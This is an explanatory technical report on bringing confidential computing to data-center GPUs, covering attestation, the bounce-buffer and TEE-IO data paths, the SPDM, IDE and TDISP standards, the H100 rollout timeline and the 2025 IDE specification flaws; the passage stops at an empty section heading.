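# Confidential computing on data-center GPUs: the time from specification to shipping product

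## What a GPU needs in order to join confidential computing

Confidential computing hides data and program code from a computer's operator while the computer is processing them. Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a program has to decrypt data before it can compute with them, and anyone who controls the machine can then read them. The problem is most serious in cloud computing, where customers send medical records, bank transactions or AI model weights to another company's machines.

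Confidential computing came to central processors first. AMD's white paper on trusted devices (2023) dates the first generation of its technology to 2016. The protection covered only the processor and its memory. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI, were not covered until the chipmaker Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022. Nvidia described it as the first accelerator with confidential computing, according to insideHPC's *At GTC NVIDIA Launches Hopper Architecture and 80 Billion Transistor GPU* (2022). A GPU is hard to include because it is a separate device, often from a different maker than the processor, and the machine's operator can tap the link between them.

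### Trusted execution environments and attestation

The standard definition of confidential computing comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group within the Linux Foundation. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the consortium, defines the field as the protection of data in use by computing inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The consortium intends it to keep out other applications on the machine, the host operating system, system administrators, the service provider, the infrastructure owner and anyone else with physical access to the hardware.

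Hardware has to provide this protection because software cannot be protected from the layer beneath it by software alone. An operating system can read the memory of any program it runs, and the hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, can normally read the memory of every operating system above it.

A confidential virtual machine is one whose memory a processor TEE protects from the host software beneath it. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's current one is SEV-SNP. The processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own key, and an engine in the memory controller encrypts data written to the memory chips and decrypts data read from them. Encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from overwriting pages of memory, so AMD's processors also keep a table of which virtual machine owns each page and check accesses against it. The virtual machine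 keeps its secrets in private memory and shares some other memory, which the host can read and write.

The host still has considerable power. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes the adversary as a "potentially misbehaving host". It adds that the host need not be malicious, but its software is so large that a customer is safer not having to rely on it. The host still creates and destroys the virtual machine, limits its processor time and can stop it at any moment, and confidential computing does not try to prevent this. The host also supplies the firmware and kernel with which the virtual machine starts, so the customer needs a way to check that the right software booted and that there is a TEE at all.

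A GPU needs to support attestation, which means providing signed evidence of what hardware it is and what firmware and configuration it runs. The chip takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software that loads, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the chip's maker can vouch for. The customer checks the signature against the maker's certificates and the fingerprint against the expected one. A careful customer releases secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights, only after both checks succeed.

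The consortium says confidential computing should resist simple physical attacks, such as monitoring a bus or plugging a hostile device into a port, but it excludes long, invasive ones, such as examining a chip with an electron microscope. Physical attacks on server memory that researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 limit what a shipped feature guarantees. For example, in *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) interfered with confidential virtual machines on both Intel and AMD processors using a device that costs about $159 in parts.

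### Why the processor shuts the GPU out

A GPU usually connects to the rest of a server over PCIe, the standard high-speed link for add-in devices. It uses direct memory access (DMA) to read and write main memory without the processor executing an instruction for each transfer. Every such request passes through the IOMMU, a unit of the host processor that translates and checks addresses. On an SEV-SNP machine, the IOMMU checks the page-ownership table and treats any device request as if host software had sent it, because the host controls the device and could have reprogrammed it. The GPU can therefore reach only the virtual machine's shared memory. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, includes this restriction in its definition of the protected area as a "memory and CPU-only environment".

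A virtual machine can encrypt a file before sending it to a disk, or a message before sending it to a network card, because neither device needs to read the contents. A GPU has to compute on the data it receives, so it must hold that data in plaintext and therefore needs its own trusted execution environment (TEE).

In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) worked out how the H100 provides a trusted execution environment (TEE). Nvidia publishes few specifications, so they relied partly on experiments and partly on patents and talks. The host normally reaches a GPU's memory and control registers through windows in its own address space, which would let it read a model's weights. In confidential mode, the H100 hides most of the control registers and sets aside most of its memory (Gu and colleagues give 90% as an example) as a protected region that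 nothing outside can read or write directly. Unlike a processor TEE, the H100 does not encrypt this memory, because the memory chips sit inside the same package as the GPU and Nvidia's design assumes that nobody will open the package to probe the wiring. The GPU also has to erase its memory between customers, because the host can detach it from one virtual machine and attach it to another.

Firmware needs protection because a hostile operator could install a modified version. The H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, but a signature is not enough, because signed firmware may be an old version with a known flaw and the host can change the GPU's security settings. The GPU therefore also produces its own attestation report, with its identity, firmware measurements and settings, for software inside the confidential virtual machine to check before it trusts the GPU with any work.

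A GPU must also restrict maintenance access. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper from Nvidia (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes how the GPU restricts the small management computer that technicians use to service a server remotely, and how it disables a debugging port. The GPU also turns off its performance counters, because an observer might use them to infer what a program is doing.

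The last part to protect is the PCIe link. An attacker can record its traffic by placing a bus analyzer between the processor and the device, as engineers routinely do. The traffic therefore needs encryption, a check against tampering, and some form of numbering so that an attacker cannot record a valid message and send it again.

### Two routes for a block of model weights

Suppose a confidential virtual machine has received and decrypted an AI model. It now holds one block of the weights in private memory, and the GPU needs that block.

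One route goes through a bounce buffer, which is unprotected shared memory through which the virtual machine and the device pass encrypted data. At startup, the Nvidia driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on secret keys using SPDM, a standard by which a device proves its identity and sets up session keys. When the block has to move:

1. The driver encrypts the block and places the ciphertext in the bounce buffer, together with a tag that will reveal any change.
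2. The GPU fetches the ciphertext by DMA. The processor allows this because the buffer lies in shared memory.
3. The GPU checks the tag, decrypts the block and stores it in its protected region.

Results travel back the same way in reverse. The host can read the buffer but will find only ciphertext. Each block needs an extra encryption and an extra copy, which *Exploring IO Support for Virtualization Based Trusted Execution Environment*, a talk from Intel (Wu, 2022), listed among the main problems with the method. The method's big advantage is that it needs no new processor feature, since confidential virtual machines already had shared memory.

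The alternative is the direct path, in which the GPU reads private memory itself. TEE-IO, the capability that allows this, combines SPDM with two PCIe standards. IDE encrypts and authenticates traffic on the link, and TDISP governs how a confidential virtual machine locks, checks and admits a device. Most of the effort comes before data moves. On an AMD machine, trusted firmware on the processor opens an SPDM session with the GPU, sets the keys for the link and has the GPU lock its configuration so the host can no longer change it. The virtual machine then checks the GPU's certificates, its signed measurements and a report of how its registers appear in memory. If these checks pass, the virtual machine instructs the processor to admit the GPU, and the firmware records this in a table that the IOMMU consults and the hypervisor cannot write to.

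After that the transfer itself is simple:

1. The GPU requests the block at its address in private memory, and the IOMMU finds that this GPU has permission.
2. The memory controller decrypts the block, and the processor's PCIe port encrypts it again for the link.
3. The GPU's own port decrypts the block on arrival, and the GPU stores it in its protected region.

Only the two ports hold the link keys, so a switch or a probe between them can read only ciphertext. Software doesn't encrypt the block for transit or put a second copy in shared memory. But the virtual machine has to place more trust in the GPU. With a bounce buffer, a compromised GPU could misuse only the data that the driver had sent it. On the direct path, it could also misuse its access to private memory, so the GPU has to pass many checks before it gets that access.

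### Who has to act before the direct path works

The direct path requires new engineering at both ends of the link and at any point between them, while the bounce buffer requires it mostly at one end.

| Party | Its part in the direct path | Its part in the bounce buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Standards bodies (DMTF for SPDM; PCI-SIG for IDE and TDISP) | Publish all three standards | Publish SPDM |
| GPU maker | Build a GPU TEE that also implements IDE and TDISP, with firmware and drivers | Build a GPU TEE with its own encryption engines, firmware and drivers |
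| Processor maker | Add device-handling firmware, new IOMMU checks and IDE in the PCIe ports | Offer confidential virtual machines |
| PCIe switch maker, if a switch sits between processor and GPU | Let IDE traffic pass through intact | Nothing new |
| Firmware and operating-system developers | Support device admission in server firmware, hypervisor, host kernel and guest kernel | Support confidential virtual machines and GPU assignment |
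| Cloud provider | Deploy, test and sell the whole combination | The same, with fewer new parts |

The direct path requires every entry in the middle column. On the hardware side, Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the GPU and the processor must both support TDISP and IDE, and any switch between them must let IDE traffic through. Intel calls its processor-side implementation TDX Connect, and AMD calls its own SEV-TIO.

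Two products that follow the same standard may not work together, so Intel publishes *tee-io-validator*, a test program that developers can use to check whether a device works with Intel's processors over SPDM, IDE and TDISP. The program's reference list includes three versions of the PCIe base specification and several amendments.

Operating systems pose a different difficulty because their maintainers answer to no single vendor. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of kernel developers, divide the Linux work into four phases: authenticating the device and encrypting the link, locking and accepting the device, setting up private memory access, and attestation. The work affects kernel code for PCI devices, virtual machines and IOMMUs, among other parts. The presenters argued that only agreement across processor architectures could justify such extensive changes to so many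 subsystems. In practice, Intel's and AMD's engineers have to settle on common code before either company's customers get the feature in the official kernel.

Even the bounce buffer took some cooperation. According to IN2P3's *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*, Intel and Nvidia validated it together and worked with Canonical, the publisher of Ubuntu Linux, on the software. But the processors they were adapting already had what the method required.

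### Milestones, and how they change a lead time

With so many parties involved, a feature has no single date of arrival. Six milestones mark its progress:

- **Specification published:** a standards body releases a final version that others can build to.
- **Chip announced:** the maker presents a chip and names the feature as part of it.
- **Chip shipping:** customers receive the chip, whether or not the feature works yet.
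- **Vendor software generally available:** the vendor supports the feature for production use, as opposed to preview or early access.
- **Mainline Linux support:** the official Linux kernel, without a vendor's patches, contains the code that the feature needs.
- **Cloud service generally available:** a cloud provider sells the feature for production use.

They need not come in this order, and one does not imply another. In its August 2025 release notes, Nvidia (2025) listed bounce-buffer support for the B200, a successor to the H100, as generally available, but required a vendor's modified Linux kernel on Intel hosts.

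For the H100, which uses the bounce buffer, the measured time from specification to product depends heavily on which milestones are chosen. Nvidia announced the chip on March 22, 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia debuts next-generation H100 GPUs, its most powerful chips yet*, 2022). It reached the market in late 2022, according to Edgeless Systems' *Nvidia Hopper H100*, but without software for its confidential mode. Nvidia opened early access to that software in July 2023 and made it generally available in February 2024. Microsoft's *Preview* (2023) invited customers to try confidential H100 machines on Azure in November 2023, and Hande's *General Availability* (2024) announced the finished product on September 24, 2024.

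| Start | End | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip announced, March 2022 | Cloud service generally available, September 2024 | 30 months |
| Chip announced, March 2022 | Vendor software generally available, February 2024 | 23 months |
| Chip shipping, late 2022 | Vendor software generally available, February 2024 | 14 to 16 months |
| Vendor software generally available, February 2024 | Cloud service generally available, September 2024 | 7 months |

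Confidential computing on the H100 took seven months or two and a half years, depending on which interval is measured. The longer figure includes the wait for the chip itself, which applied to every H100 feature. The interval from the chip shipping to the release of the vendor's software is a better measure of the delay specific to confidential computing, because customers already owned the hardware but could not yet use this feature in production.

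## Standards for device identity and link encryption, 2019 to 2021

Two standards bodies wrote the specifications that the direct path needs. DMTF, an association of companies that sets standards for managing computer systems, wrote SPDM. PCI-SIG, the consortium that maintains PCIe, adapted SPDM to PCIe and designed IDE, which encrypts the link. The first usable set of specifications took a little over a year, from December 2019 to about the start of 2021.

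### Dates of the first versions

DMTF had made a draft of SPDM public by May 2019, as Firmware Security reported in *DMTF releases Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) spec* (2019), and intended from the start for other standards bodies to build on it. Version 1.0, DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2019), is dated December 22, 2019. It credits 24 people from 11 companies, including Intel, AMD, Arm, Broadcom and Mellanox, a network chip maker that Nvidia bought in 2020, but no one from Nvidia itself. GPUs were probably not the main concern, since the glossary's examples of a device are a network card and a fan.

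With version 1.0, a device could identify itself and report its firmware, but it could not agree on keys. DMTF added key exchange and secure sessions in version 1.1 of the *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2020), dated July 15. DMTF's companion *Secured Messages using SPDM Specification* (2020), which covers encrypting messages within a session, followed on September 18.

PCI-SIG contributed IDE and two supporting documents. Data Object Exchange (DOE) gives software a mailbox for passing messages to a PCIe device. Component Measurement and Authentication (CMA) specifies how PCIe devices use SPDM. *Specifications*, PCI-SIG's public catalog, dates DOE's approval to March 12, 2020 and its publication to March 26. CMA cites that approval, so it came later, and its place in the catalog suggests the spring or summer of 2020.

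IDE is harder to date, but it seems to have been published in late 2020 or early 2021. The catalog lists it only a few entries after an item dated September 24, 2020, and two Intel engineers treated it as an established document in a webinar on September 30, 2021. Solomon (2023), in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, gives late 2021 instead, but may have meant Revision A, a corrected edition that the catalog lists close to PCIe 6.0.

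| Document | Publisher | Date | PCIe base specification that absorbed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDM 1.0 | DMTF | December 22, 2019 | None (separate standard) |
| DOE 1.0 | PCI-SIG | March 26, 2020 | 6.0 |
| CMA 1.0 | PCI-SIG | Probably spring or summer 2020 | 6.0 |
| SPDM 1.1 | DMTF | July 15, 2020 | None (separate standard) |
| Secured Messages 1.0 | DMTF | September 18, 2020 | None (separate standard) |
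| IDE | PCI-SIG | Probably late 2020 or early 2021 | 6.0 |

The last column comes from the reference list of Intel's device-testing program, *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility*. PCI-SIG first published IDE as an amendment to PCIe 5.0, although many accounts describe it as a PCIe 6.0 feature. A chip designer could therefore build it into a PCIe 5.0 product without waiting for PCIe 6.0, which was released on January 11, 2022, according to insideHPC's *PCI-SIG Releases PCIe 6.0 Specification* (2022). Measuring the lead time from that release understates it by up to about a year.

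Both supporting documents needed a second version. DOE 1.1 went into PCIe 6.1 and CMA 1.1 into PCIe 6.2. CMA 1.1 was updated to match SPDM 1.2 and, according to the catalog, fixed places where the first version had specified too little, especially in the choice of cryptographic algorithms. Two products could both follow the first CMA and still have no algorithm in common, which was a real obstacle for a multi-vendor feature. SPDM became an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706, in February 2026 (iTeh Standards, *Information technology*, 2026).

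### How PCI-SIG changes a specification

PCI-SIG had more than 830 member companies in 2021, according to slides from an IEEE (2021) event. Any member may propose a change to a specification by submitting an engineering change request. A technical workgroup considers the request and develops the text, the whole membership reviews it, and PCI-SIG publishes the result as an engineering change notice (ECN). The ECN amends the current base specification, the main document for a generation of PCIe, and the next revision incorporates the text.

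PCI-SIG's *PCI Express Access Control Services (ACS)* (2005), an older notice sponsored by AMD and Hewlett-Packard, gives an idea of the pace. The change it describes limits which devices on a machine may communicate with one another. The notice is first dated September 27, 2005, and was last updated more than a year later, on October 11, 2006. The last update highlights everything changed since the 30-day member review.

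IDE also changed after its review, because PCI-SIG had to coordinate it with DMTF's work. PCI-SIG sent its members a draft before DMTF had finished the Secured Messages document, and warned them that the key management would have to change. The final notice contains a heavily revised key-management protocol that closely follows DMTF's. PCI-SIG also strengthened the defenses against an attacker who sits between the two parties and, after asking members about key sizes, kept only 256-bit keys. IDE therefore could not have been final before September 18, 2020, however quickly PCI-SIG worked. The catalog does not date the review draft, so it is unclear how long PCI-SIG waited.

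A new base specification takes even longer. According to the PCIe 6.0 announcement that Guru3D reprinted, the last draft, version 0.9, goes to members so they can search their own patents for any that the standard would require, and PCI-SIG expects no further functional changes at that point. PCI-SIG announced PCIe 6.0 in June 2019 and released it 31 months later, but IDE avoided part of that wait because it was issued through a change notice.

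### From a certificate to an encrypted link

Setting up the link starts with the DOE mailbox, a small set of registers on the device. Host software writes an SPDM request into the mailbox and reads the device's reply from it. The two sides first agree on an SPDM version, optional features and algorithms that both support. An endpoint with version 1.2 can work with one that has only version 1.0, but only with version 1.0's features, which do not include session keys.

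Next the device presents a chain of certificates, each signed with the key of the one before it. The first belongs to an authority that the checker already trusts, and the last contains the device's own public key. Anyone can copy a certificate, so the checker also sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before, and the device signs it with the matching private key. An impostor cannot reuse a recording of an earlier session because the nonce will be different.

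The device then reports its firmware measurements, again with a signature over a fresh nonce. In CMA, "firmware" includes configuration settings as well as program code. SPDM does not specify which measurements are acceptable, so the checker has to obtain the expected values and the maker's root certificate separately. PCIe devices had no common certificate authority when the Intel engineers Makaram and Harriman answered audience questions in *Questions from the Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption Webinar*. They expected each vendor to issue its own certificates and some service to collect them. Vendors and cloud providers would have to arrange this as well.

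To agree on session keys, each side generates a temporary secret and sends the other a public value derived from it. Each then combines its own secret with the other's public value, and both get the same result without sending it over the link. The device signs a record of the messages so far, so if an attacker has altered any of them, for example to force a weaker algorithm, the signature check fails. The two sides can then exchange encrypted messages, but only through the mailbox, which is far too slow for a GPU's data.

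The fast path uses separate IDE keys, which the host sends to the device over the SPDM session while loading matching ones into the processor's PCIe port. CHIPS Alliance's *IDE_KM*, an open-source implementation of this step, labels each key with a direction, a sub-stream and a key set. The three sub-streams carry writes, read requests and replies, so a two-way link needs six keys. The second key set lets the two ports switch to new keys without stopping traffic. A final command starts the encryption.

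### One write packet on its way to memory

IDE encrypts with AES-GCM, a widely used method that hides data and detects changes in one operation. It generates a stream of random-looking bits S from a secret key and a number that must never repeat, then combines S with the data P by exclusive-or to give the ciphertext C = P ⊕ S. It also produces an authentication code, a short value that only someone with the key can compute. Makaram and Harriman (2021) give a 256-bit key and a 96-bit code in *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)*. A random guess at the code would succeed about once in 8 × 10²⁸ attempts.

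The number must not repeat, because two packets with the same number would also share S. An eavesdropper could then XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel S and get P₁ ⊕ P₂, which often reveals much of both messages. IDE avoids this with a counter at each end. In CXL's version the counter has 64 bits, so even at a billion steps a second it would take 585 years to repeat.

Suppose a GPU has finished a calculation and writes 256 bytes of results to main memory through a PCIe switch.

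1. The GPU forms a packet with a header, which contains the destination address and the length, and the 256 bytes of data.
2. The GPU's port finds that the address belongs to an encrypted stream. It puts a short prefix in front of the header with the number of the stream and the key set in use, as the design-software company Cadence explains.
3. The port encrypts the data with the key for outgoing writes and the current counter value. It computes the authentication code over the header and the data, attaches it, and advances the counter.
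4. A lower layer of the link adds a sequence number and an ordinary error check, neither of which IDE protects, and sends the packet.
5. The switch reads the address in the header, which is not encrypted, and forwards the packet.
6. The processor's port uses the prefix to select its own copy of the key and its own counter. It recomputes the authentication code, and if the two codes match, it decrypts the data and passes the write on toward memory.

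Both ends start the counter at the same value and advance it in step, so it is never sent with the packet. The counter also protects against replay. If an attacker records a packet and sends it again, the receiver's counter will have advanced and the authentication code will not match. The receiver also detects a deleted packet, because its counter no longer matches the sender's for every later packet in that sub-stream. Ordinary electrical errors do not cause this mismatch, because the lower layer detects a garbled packet and requests it again before IDE processes it.

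Because the header is unencrypted, someone with a probe on the link can see where in memory the GPU is writing, how much and when, but cannot read or change the results.

When a check fails in CXL's version, the receiver discards the bad data and all encrypted traffic after it until the link resets, and the device has to erase its secrets or block access to them. An attacker with access to the wires can therefore stop the link at will. Makaram and Harriman place denial of service outside the threat model, much as confidential computing generally accepts that the host can switch off a virtual machine.

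### Link streams and selective streams

The packet above belonged to a selective stream, which runs from the GPU to the processor's port through any switches in between. IDE also has link streams, which connect the two ports of a single link. If a link stream ends at a switch, the switch decrypts each packet and encrypts it again with different keys for the next link. The switch briefly holds the data in plaintext, so the customer has to trust it.

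The switch has no keys for a selective stream, so it cannot decrypt a packet or compute a new authentication code for one it has changed. The code covers both the header and the data, so the processor's port would reject a packet after even a harmless change to a protected field. The switch therefore has to forward selective streams unchanged, and the header has to stay readable so that the switch can route each packet.

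Solomon notes that link streams have their own advantage. If someone inserts a switch where a device expects a direct connection, the two ends will fail to set up the stream, which exposes the switch.

### The same idea in CXL

Compute Express Link (CXL) runs over the same physical connection as PCIe and lets processors and devices share memory more closely. CXL 2.0, released in November 2020, added link encryption; versions 1.0 and 1.1 had none, according to the CXL Consortium's *Upcoming Webinar*. CXL adopted PCI-SIG's IDE for ordinary device traffic, which it carries much as PCIe does, but needed a separate design for memory and cache traffic.

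That traffic moves in small fixed-size units called flits. A 96-bit authentication code on every flit would take up too much of the link's capacity, so one code covers a group of them. In containment mode, the group is 5 flits, and the receiver holds the data until it has checked the code. In skid mode, the group is 128 flits, and the receiver releases the data before checking the code. Skid mode adds almost no delay, but a device may act on false data before the check fails. Makaram and Harriman acknowledged the extra risk and left system designers to weigh it against the speed.

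Grouping also rules out selective streams for memory and cache traffic, because the flits in one group may have different destinations. A switch has to decrypt the flits, so a customer who sends CXL memory traffic through one must trust it.

### What IDE leaves unprotected

Makaram and Harriman describe IDE as "just protecting the connection". Both ends still need sound security policies, and a hostile host can carry out several attacks that do not involve the link.

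The most important gap that SPDM and IDE leave is that the host can reconfigure a GPU after the customer has checked it. The host normally sets the registers that control which memory the GPU reads and writes. If it changes one of them after the check, the command crosses the link as a valid packet, and IDE encrypts it and delivers it intact. SPDM does not prevent the change either, because a signed measurement describes the device only at the moment of signing. PCI-SIG left the locking of a device's settings to a later standard, TDISP.

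IDE also does not specify who holds the keys. Makaram and Harriman list the agent that sets up the IDE session among the parts that a customer has to trust. If the hypervisor set up the session, it would know every link key and could decrypt traffic captured by a probe on the wire. The direct path therefore assigns the job to trusted firmware on the processor.

IDE is optional. A device that depends on it must confirm that encryption is running before it accepts any secret, and must leave its secure mode if encryption stops.

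### The flaws of December 2025

On December 9, 2025, about five years after the first version of IDE, CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) disclosed three flaws in the standard itself. Four Intel employees had found them, according to The Hacker News (2025). In each case a receiver could accept old or incorrect data as genuine. The encryption algorithm was sound. The trouble lay in rules that the specification had not spelled out, which AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) describes most clearly:

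- **CVE-2025-9612, Forbidden IDE Reordering:** the specification gave too little guidance on the order of packets, so an attacker might reorder or replay encrypted ones without detection. Each counter fixes the order only within its own sub-stream, which may be part of the explanation.
- **CVE-2025-9613, Completion Timeout Redirection:** a device numbers its read requests in order to match each reply to the right one. The specification did not say clearly enough when a device may reuse a number after a request has timed out, so a late reply could pass for the answer to a newer request.
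- **CVE-2025-9614, Delayed Posted Redirection:** the specification did not fully set out how to clear out old traffic and change keys when a device moves from one user to another. A delayed write from the previous user could take effect in the next one's session.

AMD and Intel told CERT that all three affected their products. AMD named its EPYC 9005 and EPYC Embedded 9005 processors as possibly affected. Intel listed Xeon 6 processors with performance cores and the related Xeon 6700P-B and 6500P-B chips for network equipment. Nvidia, Dell, F5 and Keysight reported that they were not affected. CERT gave the status of the other 19 organizations on its list, including Arm, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, as unknown.

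AMD rated the severity of each flaw at 1.8 out of 10 because the attacks are difficult and require high privileges or access to the hardware. The low score is less reassuring for confidential-computing customers than for most computer users, because the operator of the machine has that access and is the party that IDE should keep out.

PCI-SIG issued the correction, like the original standard, as an engineering change notice. The draft, "IDE TLP Reordering Enhancement", was written against PCIe 7.0, and PCI-SIG planned to include it in versions 6.5 and 7.1. Makers can also apply it to PCIe 5.0 products, and the CERT Coordination Center directed them to an erratum for PCIe 6.0. Intel published guidance for each flaw and, for the third, recommended moving to the first production release of TDX Connect when it became available. CERT had notified AMD, Intel and Nvidia on September 2, fourteen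 weeks before the disclosure, and still expected some remedies to arrive later as firmware and hardware updates. Operating systems and applications may not detect the fault because IDE works beneath them, so customers have to rely on their suppliers for the repair.

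## TDISP: the standard for admitting a device, 2021 to 2023

Even with IDE and SPDM, the host could change a GPU's settings after the customer had checked them. PCI-SIG fixed this with TDISP, which it finished in July 2022 after roughly two years of work. The standard covers communication between the host's trusted software and the device, but not how a hypervisor or a virtual machine requests services from that software, so each processor maker had to design that interface itself.

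### Drafting and approval

Solomon wrote in January 2023 that TDISP had been "under development for almost two years". Work therefore began in early 2021 if he was counting back from the day he wrote, or in the autumn of 2020 if he was counting back from the completion of the standard. Either way, PCI-SIG started on TDISP at about the time it first published IDE.

The best date for the finished text is July 2022, which Intel (2023) gives for the ECN in *TEE-IO Device Guide*, a manual for device makers. PCI-SIG's catalog is consistent with this date, since it lists TDISP just before PCIe 6.0.1, which Intel dates to August. July could be the month of approval or of publication, but those dates were only two weeks apart for DOE, the mailbox standard.

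AMD is the clearest about its role, saying that it worked with PCI-SIG and industry partners for several years "to develop and ratify" the standard. Intel was probably involved too. Its engineer David Harriman chairs the working group for the PCIe protocol, according to PCI-SIG's *David Harriman*, and Intel published a detailed paper on the software for TDISP in September 2022, two months after the ECN.

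The ECN applied to PCIe 5.0 and 6.0, and PCI-SIG merged it into version 6.1, according to Intel's *TEE-IO Device Validation Utility*. It is chapter 11 of that version, according to the Linux patch *PCI/TSM*. Version 6.1 came out in 2023, between February, when Intel's guide still cited 6.0.1, and December 30, when Kardashevskiy (2023) cited 6.1 in *lspci*. Chip designers did not have to wait for version 6.1, because the chip-design company Synopsys was already advertising the first PCIe controllers to support TDISP in February 2023. Neustadter and Solomon (2023) describe them in *How PCIe's TDISP Architecture Improves Interface Security*.

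Designs that already had IDE needed further changes to support TDISP. The ECN changed some of IDE's rules, such as those for requests that expect a reply, and Solomon warned designers to check their existing circuits against it. The new controllers also needed signals to freeze registers and a way to report attempted changes. Intel's guide requires SPDM 1.2 as well, so a device built to the 2020 documents would have needed both hardware and firmware changes.

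CXL devices can use TDISP for their PCIe-style traffic. For their other traffic, the CXL Consortium wrote its own protocol, TSP, and added it in CXL 3.1, according to the consortium's *Compliance chapter additions for TSP* (2024).

### The two security managers

Two trusted components enforce TDISP's rules, the TEE security manager (TSM) on the host and the device security manager (DSM) inside the device. On AMD's machines, the TSM is firmware on a security processor built into the main chip. Intel uses the TDX module, the trusted software that already manages its confidential virtual machines, along with a small helper virtual machine that opens the SPDM sessions.

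The two managers communicate over an SPDM session. The hypervisor carries their messages because it controls the device's mailbox. The TSM encrypts a request, the hypervisor writes it into the mailbox, and the DSM's encrypted reply returns the same way. The hypervisor can drop or delay a message but cannot read or forge one. The managers must use the same session for TDISP messages and for the link's encryption keys. If that session ends, the link leaves its secure state and the device stops handling the customer's data.

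The managers assign a device in units called TEE device interfaces. An interface can be a whole GPU or a virtual function, which is a share of the device that appears to software as a separate device. A virtual machine can accept several interfaces, but no two virtual machines can share one. A customer who accepts even one interface has to trust the DSM for the whole device, because the DSM isolates the customers on that device from one another.

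### Four states and the messages between them

Each interface is always in one of four states. The specification calls them CONFIG_UNLOCKED, CONFIG_LOCKED, RUN and ERROR.

| State | What the interface can do | What moves it on |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Accept any configuration, and serve an ordinary virtual machine without protection | LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST, to locked |
| Locked | Report its configuration, but not use DMA or open its protected registers | START_INTERFACE_REQUEST, to running |
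| Running | Use DMA and open its protected registers to the virtual machine | STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST, to unlocked |
| Error | Nothing that would expose the customer's data; it may start erasing them | STOP_INTERFACE_REQUEST, to unlocked |

A stop request also returns a locked interface to the unlocked state, and a security fault in the locked or running state moves it to the error state.

The locked state lets the customer inspect the device after the host has configured it and the device has frozen that configuration, but before any data can move. The virtual machine requests the device's certificates and measurements over SPDM. It requests a description of the interface with a fourth TDISP message, GET_DEVICE_INTERFACE_REPORT.

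The lock request also has options, one of which forbids firmware updates while the interface is locked or running. Without that option, a device may update its firmware after the customer has measured it, and a careful customer would have to measure it again.

### The bit that marks trusted packets

IDE shows that a packet came from the port at the other end of the link, but not which software issued it. Ordinary and confidential virtual machines may share one encrypted stream, so IDE alone would not let a customer's GPU distinguish a hostile hypervisor's commands from the customer's own.

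The T bit prevents this. It is a single bit in the prefix of every encrypted packet, and it marks packets that originated in a trusted execution environment. IDE protects the bit in transit. A device opens its protected registers only if four conditions hold:

- The interface is running.
- The packet has its T bit set.
- The packet arrived on the encrypted stream that the lock request assigned to the interface.
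- The address lies within the range that belongs to that stream.

In the other direction, a running interface sets the bit on all its DMA requests and sends them only on its assigned stream.

The T bit identifies where a packet came from, but not the type of memory it is addressed to. A GPU that reads from the host cannot determine whether the address is in private memory or in memory that the hypervisor can also read. Intel calls this a known limitation and advises device makers not to keep both kinds of data in a common cache unless the cache labels each entry.

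Some traffic does not need the T bit. The host can still send ordinary configuration requests to the device without it, so the DSM has to check for harmful ones. Interrupts, which a GPU uses to report that it has finished a job, carry the bit only if the lock request selected that option.

### What the virtual machine checks

In *Software Enabling for Intel TDX in Support of TEE-I/O*, Intel (2022) lists four questions that a virtual machine must settle before it accepts an interface:

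1. Are the device's identity and measurements acceptable?
2. Does the TSM have a secure session with that same device?
3. Did the TSM set all the keys for the link?
4. Has the hypervisor configured the interface and mapped it into memory as expected?

TDISP, like SPDM, leaves the customer to define "acceptable" in the first question.

The second question guards against the hypervisor substituting another device's information. On an Intel machine, the hypervisor delivers the device's certificates and measurements to the customer's virtual machine, and it could deliver a genuine set from a different GPU. The helper virtual machine therefore computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the information when first collecting it from the device. The customer's virtual machine computes a hash of what it received and has the TDX module check whether the two match.

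The TSM knows which keys it created, so the virtual machine can settle the third question by asking it.

For the fourth, the virtual machine uses the interface report, which lists the ranges of memory addresses where the device's registers should appear. According to AMD, the report can reveal that the hypervisor mapped the ranges in the wrong order, left gaps between them, or mapped them to another device. In the last case, a virtual machine that tried to write a secret to a GPU register would send it to the other device instead.

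### When the host changes a locked setting

If the hypervisor tries to rewrite one of the GPU's base address registers while the GPU is running, it could change where the GPU's other registers appear in memory. The DSM must either block the write by making the register read-only or allow it and move the interface to the error state. In that state, the GPU stops its DMA and closes its protected registers, so the customer's data stay inside it.

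Other events have the same effect, including a failed integrity check on the link, corrupted data that the device cannot repair, and a reset of the interface. If the host resets one virtual function, normally only that customer's interface stops, but resetting the function that controls the link's encryption stops every interface on the device. Device makers can also add their own error conditions.

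The standard requires the device to stop at once rather than send the virtual machine an alarm. Intel explains that an alarm would have to pass through the host, which could block or delay it while the virtual machine kept using bad data. The virtual machine therefore has to detect the stop itself. When it next reads a register, it will usually get a value with every bit set to 1, such as 0xFFFFFFFF for a 32-bit register. Intel recommends that makers design their registers so that this value can only mean an error. The virtual machine can also query the interface's state through the TSM.

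To recover an interface from the error state, the TSM has to send a stop request, and the device has to erase the customer's data before the interface returns to unlocked. If the GPU sent a read request before the error, it must reject the reply, even if the interface is running again when the reply arrives.

### One GPU, from assignment to removal

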